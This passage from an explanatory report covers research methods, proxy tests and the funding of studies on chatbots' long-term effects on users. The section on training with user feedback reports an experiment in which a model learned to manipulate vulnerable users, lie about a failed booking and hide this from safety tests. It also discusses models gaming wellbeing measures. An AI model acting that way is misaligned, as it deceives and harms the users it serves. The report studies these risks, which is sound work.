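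In the biology laboratory trial described earlier, for example, *U* was 0.79 for completing the core tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose testing the model alone, to see whether people add anything or just pass on its answers.

The ratio is easy to interpret but unstable when few people succeed without help. If nobody does, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model had made a new kind of harm possible. But if none of the 76 people without models in the biology trial had succeeded, a single success among the 77 with models would have been enough to trigger the warning.

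Misuse research also calls for a different attitude to error. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety. Researchers who study companionship have less reason to accept false alarms, because a wrong warning could take away something that helps lonely people. Time matters in both programmes, however. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people can learn to get more out of a model through repeated use, so their ability to do harm may also grow over months.

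The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. The institute's Human Influence team also studies influence too subtle for users to notice. The team planned to test whether long contact with models that seek a relationship changes people's preferences or behaviour, and whether asking a model for advice on health, relationships or work improves wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues have since studied the second question. They found that people readily took personal advice from assistants but that their wellbeing did not improve, according to *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

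A separate team at the institute, Societal Resilience, tracks risks to society, including widespread overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market. Trials are badly suited to studying such risks. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that controlled studies can measure effects on individuals accurately and still miss changes in institutions and social life. Suppose half the people in a town start spending their evenings with chatbots. Those who don't may become lonelier too, because fewer friends are free. A trial comparing users with non-users would miss this harm because it affects both groups. Comparing whole schools or towns would be better, though it would take far more people.

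### Training models on long-term outcomes

Most of these programmes would measure harm and leave developers to fix it. But Mitchell et al. and Anderson et al. would also use long-term measures to train the model.

Developers usually show people two possible replies, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. Anderson and colleagues argue that this works for code or a summary, which people can judge at once, but not for advice about someone's life. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it may stop the user from facing the situation, but people comparing single replies would not penalize it.

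They want providers to offer at least one widely available mode, which users would choose for themselves, that developers train and test for long-term wellbeing. They describe three sources of reward, in order of cost:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these qualities lead to better outcomes.
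- A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out for the user. Each reply then earns credit for improving the prediction.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their results, for example by asking users later how much they regret what they did.

Someone who receives 50 replies a day for 90 days receives 4,500, and one questionnaire at the end doesn't show which of them mattered. The second method addresses this by crediting replies with the changes in the predicted outcome that follow them. Suppose the prediction, on a ten-point scale, starts at 5, rises to 6 and falls to 4, and the actual outcome is 7. The replies in between get +1, −2 and +3, which add up to 2, the difference between the outcome and the first prediction. The total always equals this difference, whatever the predictions in between,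 so the extra credit doesn't change the goal. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fix a badly chosen goal either.

This approach is appealing because it addresses a likely source of the problem. OpenAI's sycophantic update resulted partly from rewarding the model for users' immediate approval. Rewarding a model for how people felt weeks later would encourage less flattery.

One objection is that such training needs surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects users over time, and that nobody outside the companies audits this. They would collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. But they also want the wellbeing mode to detect lost sleep, trouble at work and growing dependence, which would require a good deal of personal information.

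Mitchell and colleagues suggest privacy techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's data before it reaches the company. For example, each phone might report truthfully three times in four whether its owner shows signs of distress, and report the opposite otherwise. If 1% of users are in distress, 25.5% of reports will say so, and the company can work back to the true 1%. But only about 3% of the people whose phones report distress will be in distress. The technique is therefore good for studying a population but nearly useless for finding the person who needs help, and finding that person is one of the purposes Mitchell and colleagues have in mind.

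Another objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the model simply does as they ask, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. It would explain its objections briefly, and users could overrule it. The researchers admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. The choice of which outcome to reward would also steer them. A model rewarded for minimizing regret might discourage people from changing careers or leaving a marriage, because some who did would regret it.

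The most serious problem is that a model might learn to change the measure instead of the outcome. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this can happen with immediate feedback. They took a small, safety-trained model from Meta and trained it further on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to do so. In another setting, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

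Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The usual tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes manipulated users more subtly instead.

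These conditions were artificial. The researchers had a language model write background details that marked the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, which probably made them easier to recognize than real people. The users also gave their ratings immediately. Asking weeks later would remove one source of error, because people might have noticed the damage by then.

It would not remove the incentive, though. A model rewarded for improving someone's loneliness score can do so by helping them make friends or by persuading them that they don't need any. The danger is greater if software estimates loneliness from the user's messages, because the model can then increase its reward by changing the subject whenever the user sounds unhappy.

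Anderson and colleagues rightly suggest using follow-up questions to evaluate models first, and to train them only after researchers have validated the questions. Developers would also need to keep some measures out of training altogether, preferably ones the model can't easily influence, such as hospital admissions or how often people see their friends.

### When the model changes before the study ends

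Suppose a developer replaces its main model every four months. A study that takes three months to prepare, a year to run and three months to analyse will report after 18 months, by which time the developer will have replaced the model four times. Even the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues tested a model, GPT-4o, that OpenAI has since retired. Developers also sometimes change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so a long study of "ChatGPT" may cover more than one model.

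In *Science* in 2025, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued that the pace of technology is only part of the problem. As the University of Cambridge describes their argument, companies leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good evidence then arrives late or not at all, which weakens the case for regulation and gives companies less reason to do the research themselves.

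Orben and Matias propose letting researchers test remedies before they have proved that a technology causes harm. Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to begin, and require less when a company obstructs research or hides its own tests. This approach makes sense for remedies that are cheap and easy to reverse. A company's secrecy is a reason not to make outsiders wait for data that only the company has, although it doesn't make harm any more likely.

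However, the remedies need testing. Many chatbots abruptly refuse to continue when a user mentions suicide. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a therapist walking out of the room, and cite research linking early or imposed endings of therapy with worse results. That research is a good reason to compare refusals with gentler endings, though it doesn't show that refusals by chatbots do harm.

A trial can test a single feature, such as memory, warmth or sycophancy, by varying it and holding the rest of the model constant, as several of the trials described earlier did. The result may then apply to later models with the same feature. Researchers can also test two features at once by dividing people into four groups: memory and warmth, memory alone, warmth alone, and neither. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 with two groups takes about 785 people in total, by the sample-size formula given earlier.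 Dividing the same 785 people into four groups can test both features, because everyone counts towards both comparisons. Testing whether memory has a larger effect when the chatbot is warm takes about four times as many people, if the difference between the two effects is also 0.2.

The assumption that results carry over to new models could still be wrong. An older model's memory might have held only a few stored facts, whereas a newer model might bring up a user's argument with their sister from last month when it is relevant. Repeating the trial with a different model would test the assumption. If memory has a similar effect in both models, it is more reasonable to expect a similar effect in a third.

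Researchers could recruit a standing panel of people and question them regularly for years, whichever models they use. They would then already know how people were doing before a new model came out. Vaccaro and colleagues ask funders to support studies that follow users across model generations, and Morrin and colleagues want a pool of consenting participants who could try different chatbot settings under supervision.

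The main difficulty is keeping participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of AI users that began with 1,182 people and had 439 (37%) about a year later. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 2,700 people to have 1,000 left after a year. In the survey, sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the paper attributes to less contact with other people. Selective dropout could have distorted this result, as in the trials described earlier. A panel also can't separate the effects of a new model from those of the season or the news if everyone gets the model on the same day.

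Companies could extend their A/B tests to a year by leaving a new memory feature off for a small, random group of users. Users with and without the feature would get every new model as it came out, so the comparison would stay current.

This method is far better than any other at detecting rare harms. Of 800 million users, 0.1% is 800,000 people. If 0.15% of them would have a crisis anyway, a comparison of two groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 0.167%. The trial of a thousand people discussed earlier could easily miss a doubling of the 0.15% rate.

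The company would still need to count crises in the same way in both groups. People may confide more in a chatbot that remembers them, so its logs could contain more signs of distress even if no more people were distressed. Questionnaires sent to random samples of both groups would help. Some users without the feature would also get it from a competitor, which would make the effect look smaller. Because the company would own the results, outsiders would need to see the plan in advance to know whether it had published all of them.

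### Proxy tests and what medicine learned about them

None of these methods can be used to assess a new model for cumulative harms on the day it is ready. A proxy test could be used that day, once experiments on people have linked the model behaviour it measures to an effect on users.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar for misuse. They would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. There is far too little data for this at present. Their review of published studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from four different tasks, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, and any formula that uses several benchmarks could fit nine numbers well by chance.

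Medicine has decades of experience with this idea. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* defines a surrogate endpoint as a marker that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives, and that should predict benefit or harm. Blood pressure, the example used earlier, is the standard example of a successful one. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering a patient's high blood pressure brings no immediate benefit. But trials had shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood pressure drugs only had to show that their drugs lowered blood pressure.

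Irregular heartbeats looked like an equally good surrogate. After a heart attack, patients with certain extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned such patients to one of three drugs or a placebo, according to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths.

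*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial with a similar result. Researchers gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks a drug called lorcainide and 47 a placebo. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still examine (8%) had severe heartbeat irregularities, compared with 13 of the 34 placebo patients (38%). The researchers concluded that the drug worked against irregular heartbeats, but by then nine lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo.

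The surrogate looked so good partly because it left out patients who had died, since they had no heartbeat to record. If we count each death as a bad result, the figures become 11 of 33 (33%) and 14 of 35 (40%), and most of the advantage disappears. A company that measured dependence only among people still using its chatbot could make the same mistake, because it would leave out anyone who had gone into hospital.

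Statisticians call the general problem the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient, even though better surrogate results usually go with better health. The usual ways of validating a surrogate can't fully rule this out. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* mentions an example besides heart drugs, in which people with osteoporosis who were given fluoride had denser bones but more fractures.

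This could happen with chatbots. If people who talk to warmer chatbots become more dependent on them, a developer might use warmth as a proxy for dependence and make its model colder. The model's score would improve, but some lonely users might move to a companion app with fewer safeguards and end up worse off. Chandra and colleagues' simulation contains another possible case, in which moderate sycophancy misled wary users more than heavy sycophancy did.

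### What validation would require

To validate a proxy test, researchers would need to randomly assign people to chatbot versions with different scores on it and follow them for months. Showing that people who use warmer chatbots are more dependent wouldn't be enough, because dependent people may choose warmer chatbots. Researchers would then need to repeat the trial with different models and different ways of changing the score. If the proxy is good, trials with larger differences in scores should also have larger differences in people's outcomes.

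That takes many trials. If ten of them showed a correlation of 0.7 between the two differences, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the proxy could be excellent or nearly worthless. AnthroBench's experiment, which measured how human a chatbot seemed after a short conversation, provides one such comparison. Researchers could quickly add others by running a proxy test on the chatbots from past trials, but only if the developers had kept the old models and let outsiders use them.

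Someone also has to decide how well a proxy task must predict the results of similar tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in one place that it should explain at least 25% of the variation in those results, and in another that a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which would explain only about 6%. A proxy that meets either threshold might be good enough for choosing which models need a proper trial first, but it isn't good enough for declaring a model safe.

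Even a well-validated proxy would become less reliable over time. Morrin and colleagues point out that fixed sets of prompts become less useful as tests once developers train on them, so testers would have to keep some secret and replace them regularly. Blood pressure has remained a useful surrogate partly because human bodies change very slowly, whereas chatbots change every few months, and a new one may make people dependent through behaviour that the old test doesn't score. Researchers would have to check the proxy against real users in each new generation, and a standing panel or a group without the feature would let them begin on the day of release.

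## Who pays for this research, and does it matter?

Year-long trials and panel surveys that run for several years need funders willing to wait for results. Much of the grant money earmarked for research on how chatbots affect people comes from the companies that sell them. Researchers may therefore depend on a company for both their funding and the data they need to find fault with its product.

### Grants from AI companies

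In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI invited proposals from 1 to 19 December 2025, offering $5,000 to $100,000 per project. Suggested topics included how people from different cultures express distress and how a chatbot can support someone who is grieving. In a January 2026 update, OpenAI reported receiving more than 1,000 applications for up to $2 million in total funding. If every grant were the maximum, that would fund 20 projects, or at most 2% of applications. OpenAI had notified the winners but didn't name them in the update.

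OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) describes a larger programme to fund studies of people aged 13 to 17. It covers emotional development, friendships and family life, and how outcomes vary with the time teenagers spend using AI. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 13 November 2026.

Anthropic's $5 million programme pays outside teams to build evaluations of users' wellbeing. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, reports that a typical grant is $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the budget would fund three to ten teams. Anthropic planned to tell applicants by 5 October 2026 whether they could submit a full proposal, and would choose the winners after that.

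Google has given $100,000 to a project that will survey the protections lawmakers and companies are introducing for people who use chatbots for emotional support. Its leaders, according to the University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026), are Jevan Hutson and Emily Tseng of that university and William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University.

At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, AI safety organisations and AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also pledged money for research on children. The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026) puts the total at €8 million ($8.9 million). OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announces $2 million for a research network on the same subject. That sum may be part of the €8 million.

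### Governments and foundations

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has made chatbot use a "highlighted topic", a subject on which it wants proposals. According to *NIH Highlighted Topic*, a summary by the University of Illinois Chicago, the agency is interested in dependency and in the effects of how often and how long people use chatbots. Research on slow harm fits this description well, but the topic comes with no budget, and applicants have to use the agency's general calls for proposals.

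The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) offers British government money to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. Its main concerns include cyberattacks and misuse. The fund also accepts other topics, so a team could propose a study of emotional dependence, but it reserves no money for that subject. The institute has also selected 20 projects in a separate programme on risks to systems such as finance and health care, but its grants page doesn't name them. The government may contribute more to this subject by paying the salaries of the institute's Human Influence team, which runs its own trials.

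Foundations have spent more on AI in general. Humanity AI pools money from several of them, and Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names recipients that work on subjects such as workers' rights, journalism and democratic institutions. None of the listed grants is for studying long-term chatbot use. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 non-profits exploring how AI could help their communities. That is more than twice the total funding in the table below that is specifically for effects on users.

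Safe Online, which funds work against online child abuse, comes somewhat closer to funding this research. IT-Online's *Safe Online looks to AI for child protection* (2026) describes 30 new grantees, including Qhala Trust in Kenya, which is developing a child-centred safety benchmark. Most of the projects it names concern sexual exploitation.

| Funder and date | Total | Per project | Subject | Specifically for effects on users? | Conditions |
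|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Dec 2025 | Up to $2m | $5,000 to $100,000 | Mental health | Yes | Company's panel chooses |
| OpenAI, Sep 2026 | $5m | Up to $1m | Teenagers' development | Yes | Report to OpenAI; publication optional |
| Anthropic, by Sep 2026 | $5m | Typically $500,000 to $1.5m | Tests of wellbeing | Yes | Results must be open source |
| Developers and safety groups (The National), Nov 2026 | €8m | Not stated | Child development | Yes | May include OpenAI's $2m |
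| Google (University of Washington), Dec 2026 | $100,000 | One project | Protections for chatbot users | Yes | Unrestricted gift |
| NIH (UIC), undated | None set | Depends on the general call | Chatbot use and health | Interest only | Applicants use general calls |
| AI Security Institute, Mar 2025 | Not stated | £50,000 to £200,000 | AI safety and security | No | Payment normally at the end |
| Humanity AI (Mellon Foundation), May 2026 | Over $18m | $500,000 for many recipients | AI and society | No | $10m kept for an open call |
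| Safe Online (IT-Online), Jul 2026 | $8.1m | 30 grantees | Child sexual exploitation | A small part | Not stated |
| OpenAI Foundation, Oct 2026 | $50m | 163 grantees | Community uses of AI | No | Unrestricted |

The five programmes that specifically fund research on effects on users total about $21 million, or $23 million if OpenAI's $2 million is separate from the €8 million. These figures are promises and upper limits, so researchers may receive less.

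### What the money buys

Anthropic's programme is meant to measure how models affect the people who use them, but it mainly pays for tests of what models write. Someone would still have to validate those tests in studies of people. A $1.5 million grant could pay for both a test and a trial to validate it, if Anthropic accepts such a proposal.

Through its mental health programme, OpenAI asked for datasets, scoring guides and accounts from people who have lived with mental illness. Much of this work suits small grants. For example, a researcher could spend $50,000 collecting the slang teenagers use for self-harm, and a company could use the list to improve its classifiers within weeks.

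The teen programme suits a long study better because it covers how patterns of use relate to development. Winners must send OpenAI an update in the first three months of 2027. A year-long study that began in November would have little more than its starting measurements by then, but OpenAI asks for early findings only where appropriate. Anthropic asks recipients in its programme on AI and the economy to share their findings within six months, which rules out a year of follow-up.

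None of these funding calls requires researchers to follow participants for a year. The NIH topic explicitly includes long-term use, and either the NIH or OpenAI's teen programme could fund a year-long study, but a team would have to propose one and be selected.

### What a year-long study costs

The payments in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial give a rough idea of the cost. Participants earned $20 an hour. The intake survey typically took 26 minutes, each of the five sessions also averaged 26 minutes, and people who finished received a $4 bonus. A typical participant therefore earned

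(26 + 5 × 26) / 60 × $20 + $4 = $56

or about $56,000 for the 992 people in the analysis. The real bill was probably $60,000 to $63,000, because 1,381 people completed the paid intake survey and 108 started the sessions but dropped out.

At the same rate, one session a week for a year would cost about $451 per person, or $451,000 for 1,000 people. OpenAI's largest mental health grant would cover about 220 people and leave nothing for staff. Split into two equal groups, 220 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.38, larger than most of the effects in the trials described earlier. Paying participants in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, at $100 for each person who finished, would have taken almost the whole grant.

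The larger grants are more realistic. A $1 million award from the teen programme could pay 1,000 people for a year of weekly sessions and leave about $550,000 for staff, ethics review and help for participants in distress.

Dropout raises the cost. Nearly 10% of the people who started Akbulut and colleagues' sessions left within five days. If a year-long trial lost people at the same rate as the survey of AI users mentioned earlier, it would have to recruit 2,700 people to finish with 1,000. If the other 1,700 left steadily over the year, the sessions would cost about $834,000.

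Some long studies are much cheaper. Researchers could ask people who already use chatbots to fill out a ten-minute questionnaire every month. This would cost $40 per person a year, so a $100,000 grant could cover 1,000 people for a year and leave $60,000. The study would have the usual limitations of observational research, but it would at least show who got worse and when.

A small trial can also be worthwhile if the effect is large. In the earlier example, where the effect grows steadily to *d* = 0.50 over a year, researchers needed 63 people per group. Paying those 126 people for a year of weekly sessions would cost about $57,000, almost the same as paying 992 people for five days. Money is therefore only part of the problem, because funders also have to accept waiting more than a year for an answer.

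The timing of payment matters too. The AI Security Institute normally pays at the end of a project, although it may agree to pay part of the money at milestones. Participants expect to be paid every week, so a university would have to advance most of the cost, which a small charity might not be able to do.

### Are the grants too small to help?

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (December 2025), J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps accused OpenAI of offering too little money for research that couldn't succeed without the company's data. They compared OpenAI's maximum grant of $100,000 with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research grant of $642,918 in 2024. Matias is also one of the two researchers who argued in *Science* that evidence arrives too late.

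They argue that underfunded studies give inconclusive results, which add to the uncertainty while the company appears to be acting responsibly. They compare the programme with Meta's 2019 grants of $50,000 each to six scientists studying Instagram and wellbeing. According to a court ruling they cite, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing its own researchers to change their work to limit the company's legal liability.

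Matias and Epps's argument that grants are too small is right for mental health trials, but too sweeping for the cheaper work that OpenAI mostly asked for. It has also weakened since they made it. A $1 million grant for research on teenagers is well above the median they cite, as are many of Anthropic's grants. Their complaint about data still applies to these larger grants.

They also report from their own research that families who blame a technology company for a relative's death refuse to speak to scientists who take its money. These families may hold the transcripts that researchers most need, so a company could make a study of severe cases harder by funding it.

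### Does sponsorship affect what researchers find?

Research on social media gives some idea of how far company influence can spread. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff. Under the journals' own rules on competing interests, 49% of the articles had a tie that the authors should have disclosed, but readers could find a tie in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

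The ties to companies were concentrated among a few authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received support from or collaborated with each company, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors who often published research about social media in these journals were especially likely to have ties. The academic editors who decided which articles to accept were also especially likely to have them, and none of the published articles disclosed the editors' ties.

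A tie doesn't prove bias. The most common kind was a past collaboration, and a link to Microsoft counted even in an article about Twitter. The study also didn't test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favourable to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence from many other fields that research linked to industry tends to favour industry, but the effect may not be the same size in chatbot research.

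They did find that ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work. In research on mental health, ties were about as common as expected. Companies may prefer to fund research that traces problems to users' choices. Researchers who study those choices may also have more reason to work with companies.

Sponsorship can distort the evidence even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a chatbot causes gradual harm, which a short trial detects 10% of the time and a long trial 80% of the time. If researchers run ten of each, about nine of the 20 trials will find harm. If a company then pays for 20 more short trials, about 11 of the 40 will find it, and the share of trials that find harm falls from 45% to 28%. The company may have chosen short trials for an innocent reason, such as wanting answers before its next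 release.

### Company authors on the leading trials

Akbulut and all eight co-authors were at Google DeepMind, and an internal ethics board approved their trial. OpenAI staff worked with MIT on the trial by Fang and colleagues. Half of the researchers who tested Flourish had a financial link to the company behind it.

We should still take these trials seriously. Akbulut and colleagues registered their main questions in advance and published a result that is awkward for a chatbot company. After five days of asking a model for advice, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends and experts. Laura Weidinger, one of the nine researchers, also led the 2023 paper that criticized the field for testing models without studying the people who use them.

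The greater risk comes from trials that outsiders never hear about. A company can run a hundred experiments on its users and publish only the three it finds interesting or harmless. Readers can check a published trial against its registered plan, but this won't reveal trials that were never registered.

### Who controls the grants?

OpenAI's staff and advisers choose the winners in both of its programmes. In the teen programme, they consider whether a project would complement OpenAI's internal research, and they may prefer studies of ChatGPT. That preference is reasonable in itself, since so many people use ChatGPT. They also consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favour AI companies.

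OpenAI encourages grant winners to publish but doesn't require it. They must send the company a final report, so OpenAI could learn of a harm that the public never hears about. A researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason not to publish such a finding, even if OpenAI never asks them to withhold it.

Anthropic's terms, as Vota describes them, give researchers more protection because the company can't veto or delay findings and grantees must disclose who funded the work. Anthropic still decides which teams get money and has published its own view of what makes an evaluation good. The researchers can spend Google's unrestricted gift as they see fit, but Google has an interest in which protections lawmakers adopt.

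The Paris pledges come with a charter on independence. OpenAI says that under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. These are the strongest publication terms of the company-backed programmes, but Boursorama's *IA générative* (2026) notes that the charter isn't binding.

Funding can also create conflicts of interest for organisations that test chatbots. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* mentions that the OpenAI Foundation supports a youth AI safety institute at Common Sense Media. Common Sense Media was one of the groups that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in 2025. Readers of its future reports on ChatGPT should know about this support, though it doesn't make the tests wrong.

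### If only companies have the data

A researcher who refused all contact with AI companies would miss some of the best evidence, because only a chatbot's owner can analyse all its traffic or withhold a feature from a random group of users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies are in the same position, and that studies with their staff often produce new insights. Articles with industry ties attracted about twice as much attention as those without, possibly because their data were better.

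But cooperating with companies has drawbacks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues quote an early warning that a few privileged academics could use private data to publish results that nobody else can check. Those academics also have a reason to avoid offending a company that can withdraw their access at any time.

Researchers can get access to a model more easily than records of how people use it. Anthropic offers its grantees access to Claude, which lets them send it thousands of test messages but doesn't show how a real person's conversations changed over six months. Matias and Epps consider usage records the most valuable thing OpenAI could give researchers, and think it could share them while protecting users' privacy. OpenAI is working with Estonian and Stanford researchers to study the introduction of ChatGPT in schools across Estonia. Whether other studies should copy this arrangement depends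 on what data the researchers can see and whether they can publish without OpenAI's approval.

### Separating the money from the choice of research

Companies can pay for research without deciding who does it if they contribute to a pooled fund and an independent panel chooses the projects. Humanity AI shows that foundations can pool money for AI, and the research network for children may become an example that includes companies. If the fund is voluntary, a company can still stop contributing after an unwelcome result. Companies would therefore need to commit the money several years in advance, which would also suit longitudinal studies.

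Following a suggestion by the scholar Alondra Nelson, Matias and Epps propose that AI companies give 3% to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, as the Human Genome Project did for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. A company with a research budget of $1 billion would pay $30 million to $50 million a year, more than all the funding in the table that is specifically for effects on users. The money could easily pay for several year-long trials, but it would also have to cover other safety research, and someone would have to define what counts as a research budget.

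Funding does not give researchers access to records that a company refuses to share. A coalition led by France, Spain, Kenya and Australia has called on developers to voluntarily open their models and data to independent researchers, according to El Balad's *إطلاق خارطة طريق لتحالف حقوق الطفل وحمايته في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report. It also wants companies and foundations to fund independent research on children. A company with worrying records has the least reason to share them voluntarily, so a legal duty would be more effective. When Matias and Epps wrote, European regulators were still deciding whether OpenAI would have to give researchers data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms.

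Journals could act without a new law. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend stronger disclosure rules, and journals could apply them to editors and reviewers as well as authors. For research on chatbots, a useful disclosure would also state who supplied the data, whether the company could delay publication, and whether other researchers can get the same access.
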